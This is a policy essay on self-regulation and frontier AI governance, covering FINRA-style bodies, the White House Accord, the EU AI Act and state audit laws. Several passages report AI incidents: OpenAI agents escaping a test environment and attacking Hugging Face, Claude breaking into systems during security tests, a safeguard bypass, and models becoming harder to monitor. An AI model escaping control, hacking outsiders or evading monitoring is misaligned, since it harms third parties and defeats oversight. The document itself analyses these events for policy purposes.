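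FINRA's harshest penalty works only because the law makes membership compulsory, which weakens its argument that it is purely private. The more power a government gives a private body to punish, the more reason courts have to treat its punishments as the government's own.

The court's remedy makes firms more willing to accept a severe penalty. Suppose a broker faces a 10% chance of wrongful expulsion and the SEC would catch half of such mistakes. If the SEC reviews each case before the firm closes, the chance of wrongful expulsion, q, falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Under the joining condition of the two-developer game, the highest penalty a firm would willingly accept then rises from 20 to 40. However, a broker that is cheating its customers can stay in business during the review.

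### Shared risk, exclusion and government

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one firm's failure may cost the others | Public permission to operate, and money | Reputation | Investors' trust |
| Who checks | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Each company itself | FINRA staff |
| Strongest penalty in the body's own hands | A bad grade that all the chief executives see | Expulsion from the trade association, never used | Expulsion from the industry |
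| What the government adds | The NRC can close a plant | The EPA enforces pollution law, but not the code | The law compels membership and the SEC reviews penalties |

Nuclear companies founded INPO and opened their plants to each other because they shared liability. Shared liability was not enough at Peach Bottom, where the company resisted even though it knew that it was endangering the whole industry's future. The decisive step was the NRC's order to close the plant. Rees makes a similar judgement about the industry as a whole, and King and Lenox quote his description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

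In terms of the game, nuclear companies also stood to lose almost nothing if inspectors saw their secrets. Most of them sold electricity in their own areas at prices that regulators controlled, so an engineer from another company who toured a plant could not take away its customers. Offshore oil companies do compete, so their losses could be large. The government's chief offshore regulator warned the Deepwater Horizon commission that these companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see their technology.

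Chemical companies also shared a problem, but it was mainly a bad reputation. King and Lenox note that a trade association can repair a reputation by changing what people think, without changing what its members do. Neither the threat of exclusion nor the government backed the code, and the shared interest alone did not make members cleaner than non-members.

FINRA can enforce its rules because the government shuts firms without FINRA membership out of the market. Brokers share an interest in investors' trust, but FINRA doesn't depend on it, because even a firm that cares nothing for other firms' reputations has to keep its membership. Since almost every broker must join, there is no comparison group of non-members, as there is for Responsible Care. This makes FINRA's effect on how honestly brokers behave harder to establish than its powers.

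### Do these bodies shelter the firms that run them?

Critics object that an industry's own regulator puts the industry's interests ahead of everyone else's. It may persuade the government not to intervene, conceal what its worst members do, or help established firms keep prices high.

There is fairly strong evidence that self-policing can keep government from regulating. American electricity companies that had opposed rules on coal ash adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the EPA stepped back from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash sludge. The oil industry's trade association favoured voluntary practices and resisted a compulsory safety system for years, until the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. The government might have acted slowly anyway, but the voluntary schemes gave it an excuse.

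*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of leaving the nuclear industry to regulate itself. It counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing from at least some of 62 plants, including some that the NRC had considered settled as early as 1978. This is evidence that the NRC was slow, but it does not establish that INPO was the cause. In the Peach Bottom case, INPO asked Philadelphia Electric to show INPO's criticism of the company to the NRC's senior managers, which counts against the strongest version of the charge.

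INPO's secrecy shelters weak plants from customers and neighbours who might otherwise put more pressure on them. The Union of Concerned Scientists has asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial, and critics ask the same about credit rating agencies. In the chemical industry, the dirtier companies readily joined Responsible Care, which fits the suspicion that some of them wanted protection from criticism.

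Stockbroking provides the clearest evidence that self-regulation can protect established firms' profits. The New York Stock Exchange policed its own members for generations and required them all to charge minimum commissions, until the SEC abolished these in 1975. In 1996 the SEC censured the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's main predecessor, for failing to properly investigate Nasdaq dealers who had kept the gap between their buying and selling prices artificially wide, at investors' expense. The SEC also found that the dealers had too much influence over the association, which then had to separate its regulatory staff from the business of running the market.

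## The proposed American standards body for frontier AI

In 2026 Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang reportedly warned President Trump that a proposed standards body for frontier AI would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The body was meant to start with voluntary tests and later decide which models could enter the American market. By December the companies had instead signed a one-page pledge with no penalties.

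### Hassabis's proposal

In June 2026 the American government showed that it could already take an AI model off the market. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The commerce secretary put both models under export controls, and Anthropic had to disable them worldwide overnight. TechCentral reports that the company disputed how serious the flaw was and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook.

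After the shutdown, American developers could no longer expect to compete freely without a common authority, because an official might halt a model without warning. This made a body with published tests look better, although it would not have taken away the government's power over exports.

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body, modelled on the brokers' regulator FINRA, would set benchmark scores above which a model counted as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a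 frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew.

The body would need leading experts and a lot of computing power, so industry would pay most of the cost. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, who let anyone download their models. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, such as those of start-ups and universities.

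The body would have had no penalty for non-compliance during its voluntary phase. Hassabis expected prestige to attract developers, but a company would qualify as a "Frontier Lab" by building a capable model, whether or not the model was safe. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission quoted by TechCentral, noted that comparable international bodies worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

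Exclusion from the American market would be a real penalty, but the test would apply only to models that a company wanted to release. That July about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which a pre-release test might never have covered.

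The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the plan within a day. Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, called it "a good starting point for discussions".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed with the aim but wanted a different enforcer. In June he had argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would have the government's authority, so it would not need developers to join. But Congress would have to create it, and it would answer to the president.

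In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) points out that since a Supreme Court decision in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. An official whom the president can dismiss might spare a developer the president favours and punish one he dislikes. The chance of a wrongful penalty, q, would then differ between rivals, as it does when a company captures its regulator. Hassabis's design might have had the same problem, since Gadinis reports that the Treasury wanted its version of the body to answer to a Treasury official.

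### What the opponents said in public and in private

In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modelled on FINRA. But in the week of 17 August, Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national regulator in a call with Trump, according to a Politico report summarised in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). The White House was considering two industry-run designs, one based on FINRA and the other on the film industry's voluntary ratings.

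On 17 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang had each argued against the body to Trump. Their main argument was that it would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump*. A Korean summary by 정 (2026), *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, adds that they objected to how the body would be composed and run.

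Their public statements put the emphasis elsewhere.

| | In public | To Trump in private, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Every developer has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely | Raised concerns about a regulator in August; argued that the body would strengthen the leaders |
| Huang | The industry can have speed and safety together and needs no new laws | Argued that the body would strengthen the leaders |
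| Musk | Hassabis's plan was thoughtful and a good start; Amodei was right to warn of the dangers | Argued that the body would strengthen the leaders |

Musk's positions on slower development and on Hassabis's proposed regulator need not conflict. In July, he welcomed the plan for the regulator only as a basis for discussion. In September, when Amodei called for slower development, Musk wrote "Dario is right", but this did not mean that he supported the regulator, as the Polish outlet Super Biz notes in *Miliarderzy poszli do Trumpa. W tle wielka walka o przyszłość AI*.

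The White House drafted an executive order on the body, but the order stalled, and accounts differ on why. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. NDTV Profit reports that officials told AI executives an agreement was proving difficult because other chief executives kept contacting the president.

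All these causes may have contributed. 정 reports that Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted more oversight, while his AI adviser David Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible. Trump feared that slowing AI development would help China. He may therefore have needed little persuading, and the order of events does not prove that the calls ended the plan.

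### Would the body have protected the leaders?

Hassabis's own text partly supports the opponents' argument about entrenchment. He wanted the body to develop its first tests in consultation with the frontier developers, and only later to write tests they had not seen. A company that helps write a test knows what it measures. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

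Some rules might also unintentionally favour the leaders. Hassabis wanted developers to work with the body on serious flaws found after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every user, or switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. An open-source developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so it would find a strict rule about flaws much harder to follow, even if the rule were sensible.

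The charge is weaker with regard to small companies, because the body would have exempted models below the frontier. Meta and xAI are large companies that could presumably have sought a say in the body. If five American developers had each held one industry seat, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have outvoted Meta and xAI three to two. But TechCentral reports that independent experts were to hold a majority on the board, so the three would have needed the experts' support. Much would have depended on who chose these experts, which Hassabis did not specify.

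Everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Meta was trying to catch up with the companies that favoured the plan, and those companies would gain if testing delayed their rivals. These interests are a reason to examine both sides' arguments closely, but they do not show which side is right.

Someone who mainly feared capture could have asked for more independent seats, a right of appeal to a court, or a rule that kept developers out of test design. The three reportedly complained about the body's composition, but they are not known to have proposed a better-balanced one. Huang's rejection of all new laws goes well beyond what fear of capture would require. Zuckerberg's motive is harder to judge because he soon accepted outside auditors, though each company would hire its own.

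Zuckerberg argued publicly that companies have a strong incentive to fix unsafe models because customers will not buy a dangerous product. This argument is strongest when the product harms the customer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed an outsider, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI had never sold to anyone.

### The antitrust problem

Rivals who set standards together also risk breaking competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, and a coordinated slowdown in AI development could count as such an agreement. When Amodei called for a slowdown of this kind in September, he wrote that the government would need to grant "a narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety.

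Andrew Ferguson responded a few days later. He chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought such companies wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors. He said this was his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic.

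Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few companies with shared commercial interests write the rules under the protection of a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Sacks accused OpenAI and Anthropic of being a duopoly that wanted a pretext for a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

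Sacks's description of the market does not fit well with Ferguson's. In August Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited new models arriving almost every week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He saw bigger risks in the supply of chips, power and construction. If he was right, the leading developers were not yet entrenched, which weakens the claim that they already had a duopoly to defend. But it also means a regulator could do more harm to competition.

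Whether the companies need a waiver depends on what they want to do together:

- **Sharing technical warnings** is the safest. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies did it properly.
- **Agreeing on safety tests** is less certain. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies should have stressed joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a mere consequence.
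- **Agreeing to slow down** is the riskiest, because courts may treat it as a plain restriction of output. Holland & Knight find that existing protections for joint research cover it only in part.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues by contrast that an agreement to slow down increases output in the end if it prevents a catastrophe, and that existing law protects such an agreement. No court appears to have ruled on this question for AI.

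Even supporters of cooperation disagreed about whether a waiver was necessary. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for one if the three companies discussed only safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. It adds that the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

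A common standard can also harm the public if companies agree not to exceed it. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers a total of about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. An AI standards body would have to leave its members free to go beyond its standards and to compete on safety.

The chemical industry's trade association found that punishing a member is even riskier. If three developers expelled a fourth from a body whose approval customers wanted, the fourth could accuse its rivals of conspiring to shut it out. That accusation would be harder to sustain if the government required membership and reviewed penalties, as it does for brokers. Without that government role, an AI body would lose its strongest penalty and part of its legal protection.

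### A Standards Authority without the government

On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 writes that the White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus before it would get more involved.

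According to people familiar with the plan, the authority would do four things:

- support testing by outsiders before developers release a model
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how developers should carry out promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

Most of this is writing rules and organising verification. Stan reports that the companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers or settled who could join. The working group was still discussing whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources.

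The group had discussed well-known figures for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI until June. It had not yet approached all of them. While advising Trump, Krishnan had promised that there would be no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI.

The lobbying against Hassabis's plan may have had the odd result of giving the three leaders more control over the new authority than they would have over a body with an independent majority and government oversight. But they could not use it to keep Meta or xAI off the market. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments, but might come under the standards later if their models became capable enough.

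An authority like this resembles Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, more than FINRA, because a developer it expelled could keep selling its models. Expulsion would hurt a developer only if insurers, large customers or the government refused to deal with uncertified developers, much as the nuclear insurer charged more for plants with bad grades. If that happened, it would be much more reasonable to fear that the leading developers were using the authority to keep out competitors.

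The three companies also appeared willing to start the authority while major rivals stayed out. In the experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues, most groups refused to found an enforcement body when some players stayed out. But members of that body had to give up all their points, whereas members of the AI authority might not have to give up much. The companies do not appear to have launched the authority by early December 2026.

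### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name his administration now prefers for AI. Ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* lists the executives as Amodei, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. They promised four layers of checks:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
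2. A team inside the company makes sure that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies' promise goes further than Hassabis's proposal in one respect. They agreed to check their models during training and to stop them from hacking into other systems, so the promise covers internal models like the one involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

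Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties for companies that break their promises and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. The accord also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn its steps into law, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

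Zuckerberg reportedly helped shape the agreement. A source told Semafor that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the Accord at a state dinner the week before (Ashley Gold, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, 2026). He publicly called it a significant positive step. The Accord matched his stated view that each company should be responsible for its own models, and it created no common authority.

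If the source is right, the Accord took about a week to go from idea to signing ceremony, while the plan for a regulator had been stuck for two months. Fearon's argument predicts such quick agreement when parties do not expect to be bound. This also helps explain why both Amodei, who wanted an agency that could block models, and Huang, who wanted no new laws, signed the Accord. Signing required little of either man and left both free to press for what they preferred.

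The voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 suggest that such pledges can have some effect but may not last. Reviewers later found progress on some commitments, such as security testing, and less on others, such as public reporting. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 of the companies whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said yes (*Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nobody could tell which improvements the companies would have made anyway, the same difficulty that Downs and his co-authors found with treaties.

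The Accord may also have been meant to prevent a law. Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy. Its vice chair, Emil Michael, said in November that the force wanted to give Americans confidence in the companies, because otherwise "535 legislators" might write a regulation that killed the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. American electricity companies had similarly avoided federal rules on coal ash with a voluntary plan.

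On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories and agreed on some deadlines with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the details from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
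| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

These dates make the promises easier to check, since outsiders can at least ask in January whether a company has hired anyone. But a company may have to choose its auditor a month before it has a minimum standard for the auditor to apply. A committee of the company's own board will be the first body to review whether it has kept to the Accord.

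### What an auditor chosen by the company can enforce

An auditor hired under the Accord can report faults to the board committee and, as a last resort, resign, but it cannot delay a release or fine anyone. Its influence depends on whether the directors listen and whether anyone outside the company learns what it found.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, criticism sent to the board had more effect than criticism of the managers, but only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut the plant down. No federal agency has the commission's role under the Accord, although some state laws provide for outside audits.

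The auditor also has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose each client is worth 1 to an auditor over the life of the contract, and the auditor finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault, there is a 50% chance that it loses the client, so its expected loss is 0.5. If it hides the fault, there is a 10% chance that the truth comes out and every client leaves, so its expected loss is 0.1 times the number of clients.

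| Who chooses the auditor | Clients | Expected loss from reporting | Expected loss from hiding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The company | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The company | 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Someone else | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

With these invented numbers, an auditor chosen by the company is safe to trust only if it has at least six clients, the same as the number of companies that signed the Accord. Large accounting or consulting firms have many other clients to lose, but they may know less about frontier models. If someone else chose the auditor, so that it could not lose the contract for an honest report, even an auditor with one client would do better to report faults. A certifying body could also help by revoking the certification of auditors who hide faults.

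Many people care about doing their job well, so the threat of losing business is not the only thing that keeps auditors honest. The calculation also leaves out the law. Ferguson says the FTC has focused its AI cases on companies whose products do not live up to their marketing. A company that advertised its outside audit while ignoring the results might conceivably face such a case, but nobody appears to have tested this.

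Gadinis thinks AI companies can copy the way accounting standards became independent. In 1973 professional bodies set up an international committee to write these standards, and it operated as a club for a quarter of a century. In 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its full-time members left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

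This is encouraging for a private authority that starts out too close to its founders. But the change took 28 years, and the accountants made it under pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which had refused to recognise the standards unless their organisation reformed. The White House has made no such demand of the AI companies.

Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a stricter arrangement in October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, a federal institute would write the safety standards, and independent auditors would verify that developers met them before releasing the most dangerous kinds of model. Developers would have to give the auditors enough access to assess the risks. An unfavourable finding could delay a release. Congress had passed no such law when senators left for the autumn elections.

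### Which evaluators are neutral?

Even a company that wants an independent evaluator may struggle to find one its critics will accept. Much of the argument is about METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei has suggested giving organisations like it permanent access to the leading companies, similar to an employee's.

Critics complain that people at METR have close ties to the companies they examine. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR says it takes no money from frontier developers.

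The critics also object to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. The two complaints imply opposite errors. An evaluator who is friendly with a company might overlook its faults, which would lower p, the chance that the company suffers for a breach. An evaluator who already believes frontier AI is too dangerous might find fault with a careful developer, which would raise q. Curi reports no example of METR making either mistake, but a company that fears false accusations has reason to care whether its evaluator appears biased.

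The planned Standards Authority could complicate these ties further. 李 lists both Christiano and Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, as possible scientific advisers. If Barnes took the post, she would be advising a body that certifies auditors while running an organisation that might want to be certified. She could stand aside from decisions about METR, but she would find it difficult to avoid every decision about its competitors.

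Some of this overlap is hard to avoid. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. An evaluator with no ties to the field might miss what an insider would notice. Booz Allen, a large government contractor that evaluates AI systems for its clients, is more distant from the research community. Its head of AI says many existing evaluations leave out important things, such as how often a model writes software with security holes.

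Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models. Reviewers from a rival company would have the necessary skill and little reason to be lenient. But they might exaggerate faults, and they would learn how a competitor's model works. Unlike the nuclear companies that inspect each other's plants, AI companies compete for the same customers worldwide.

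## AI rules backed by governments: the European Union and American states

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has been able to fine an AI developer or keep its model off the market, powers that neither the planned Standards Authority nor the White House Accord gives anyone. On that date its executive, the European Commission, began enforcing the parts of the AI Act that cover general-purpose AI. Several American states have also passed or considered laws for frontier developers and, like the EU, can regulate them without their consent.

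A developer can still leave the EU, which is sovereign only over its own territory. The developer will stay if its profit there exceeds the cost of complying plus qF, the expected loss from wrongful penalties. Suppose a company has worldwide sales of 100, makes a profit of 5 in Europe, spends 1 on complying and faces a maximum fine of 3. Even if it were sure to be wrongly fined the full 3, it would still make 1 by staying. A small country where it made only 0.5 could not hold it to the same rules, because the company would leave rather than spend 1 on complying.

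### What companies gained by signing the EU code

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as biological attacks or loss of human control. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

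The law applies to companies whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives them an agreed way to prove that they comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that officials will focus on checking whether signatories keep to the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses that benefit for the subjects that chapter covers. The Commission also promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

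*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright provisions an over-reach and said other parts of the rules would harm innovation.

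Meta did not sign any part of the code. Kroet (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The first complaint contradicts the Commission's promise of greater certainty. The second is a reason not to sign even if the enforcer is fair, because a signatory may take on duties that the law doesn't impose.

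A company deciding whether to sign can weigh the code's extra duties against the protection it gets. Suppose its worldwide sales are €100 billion, so its maximum fine is €3 billion, and signing cuts its chance of wrongly receiving that fine from 3% to 1%. Signing is then worth €60 million, and the company should refuse if the extra duties would cost more. Meta may have expected higher costs than its rivals did, or less protection.

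Following the code protects companies less than it may appear to. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper by Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), companies may use the code to demonstrate compliance, but the law presumes compliance only for those that follow formal European standards. No such standard yet exists for general-purpose models.

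The code also leaves a lot of judgement to the companies. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is a cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures, which would make its model look less dangerous. An enforcer comparing the two reports would see differences that came more from the companies' methods than from their models.

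### The Commission's powers

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can put increasing pressure on a developer:

1. It discusses the company's practices informally, which the European Commission describes as its first choice.
2. It formally requests documents and information.
3. It demands access to the model and evaluates it.
4. It requires the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
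5. The Commission fines the company.

Unlike the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Commission can both investigate and punish, although a company can challenge it in the EU's courts.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is therefore about eleven days' sales. If such a company thinks it has an even chance of being caught and fined in full, its expected loss is about five and a half days' sales. The fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain more than that by skipping a safety test, but the threat of losing the European market might.

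### How the Commission has used its powers

By early December 2026 the Commission had fined no one under the rules for general-purpose models. Its only known formal actions were requests for information.

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| Late August | Asked providers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring |
| Late August | Asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their training data |
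| By mid-October | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models hacked other organisations |
| November | Asked both companies further questions and received their replies |

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests for information to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The companies asked about training data had not published the required summaries or taken part in the informal talks.

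The later requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and three break-ins by Anthropic's Claude during security tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

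The replies arrived on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026)). The Commission then planned to open formal proceedings against both companies before the end of the year, though it might wait until January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

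### Does the Act cover a laboratory test?

The companies cannot opt out of the AI Act, but they may be able to argue that it doesn't cover the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. But KultureGeek points out that the Act obliges providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks from developing them. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

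Whether the exemption for pre-release research applies may depend on which model was involved. A company that tests a model already on sale in Europe can hardly call that pre-release research. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI model. If the exemption covers such models, European enforcement has the same gap as Hassabis's proposed pre-release test.

The Commission also relies heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the ability to check those claims, and to follow its requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

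Punishing an American company may also provoke its government. Soares reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of severe consequences. The Commission could decide that a justified fine was not worth a trade dispute. Developers that expected this would lower their estimate of p, the chance of punishment for a real breach. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape the years that followed.

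### Audits and penalties in American states

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It does not require an outside audit. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, $1 million is about 26 minutes of sales. The legislature had originally voted for maximums of $10 million and $30 million.

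Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Laws of this kind normally let the developer hire its own auditor and leave punishment to the state's attorney general. An auditor hired this way would have the same reason to keep quiet as one hired under the Accord, but a developer that skipped the audit would break the law.

California has considered regulating AI auditors. AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require them to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take complaints. Companies would still choose their auditors, and the bill targets misconduct by auditors, not developers. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could choose among these bodies, and certification would help them defend against lawsuits over injuries or damage. A body could withdraw a certificate,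 and the attorney general could revoke the body's licence.

### The federal effort to override the states

Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) connects the order with fear of falling behind China. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states can keep enforcing their rules unless Congress or a court overrides them.

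Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law SB 53, which the final text of New York's RAISE Act resembles. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the New York act while calling for a federal law. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped finance a political fund that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the act. Meta put money into political funds that supported state candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards.

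Developers have a fair reason to prefer one federal rule. If each of five states has a 2% chance of wrongly penalising a company in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10%. But a company that hoped for a weak federal law, or none, would use the same argument. A developer's case for a single rule is more convincing if it also supports a federal bill with real penalties.

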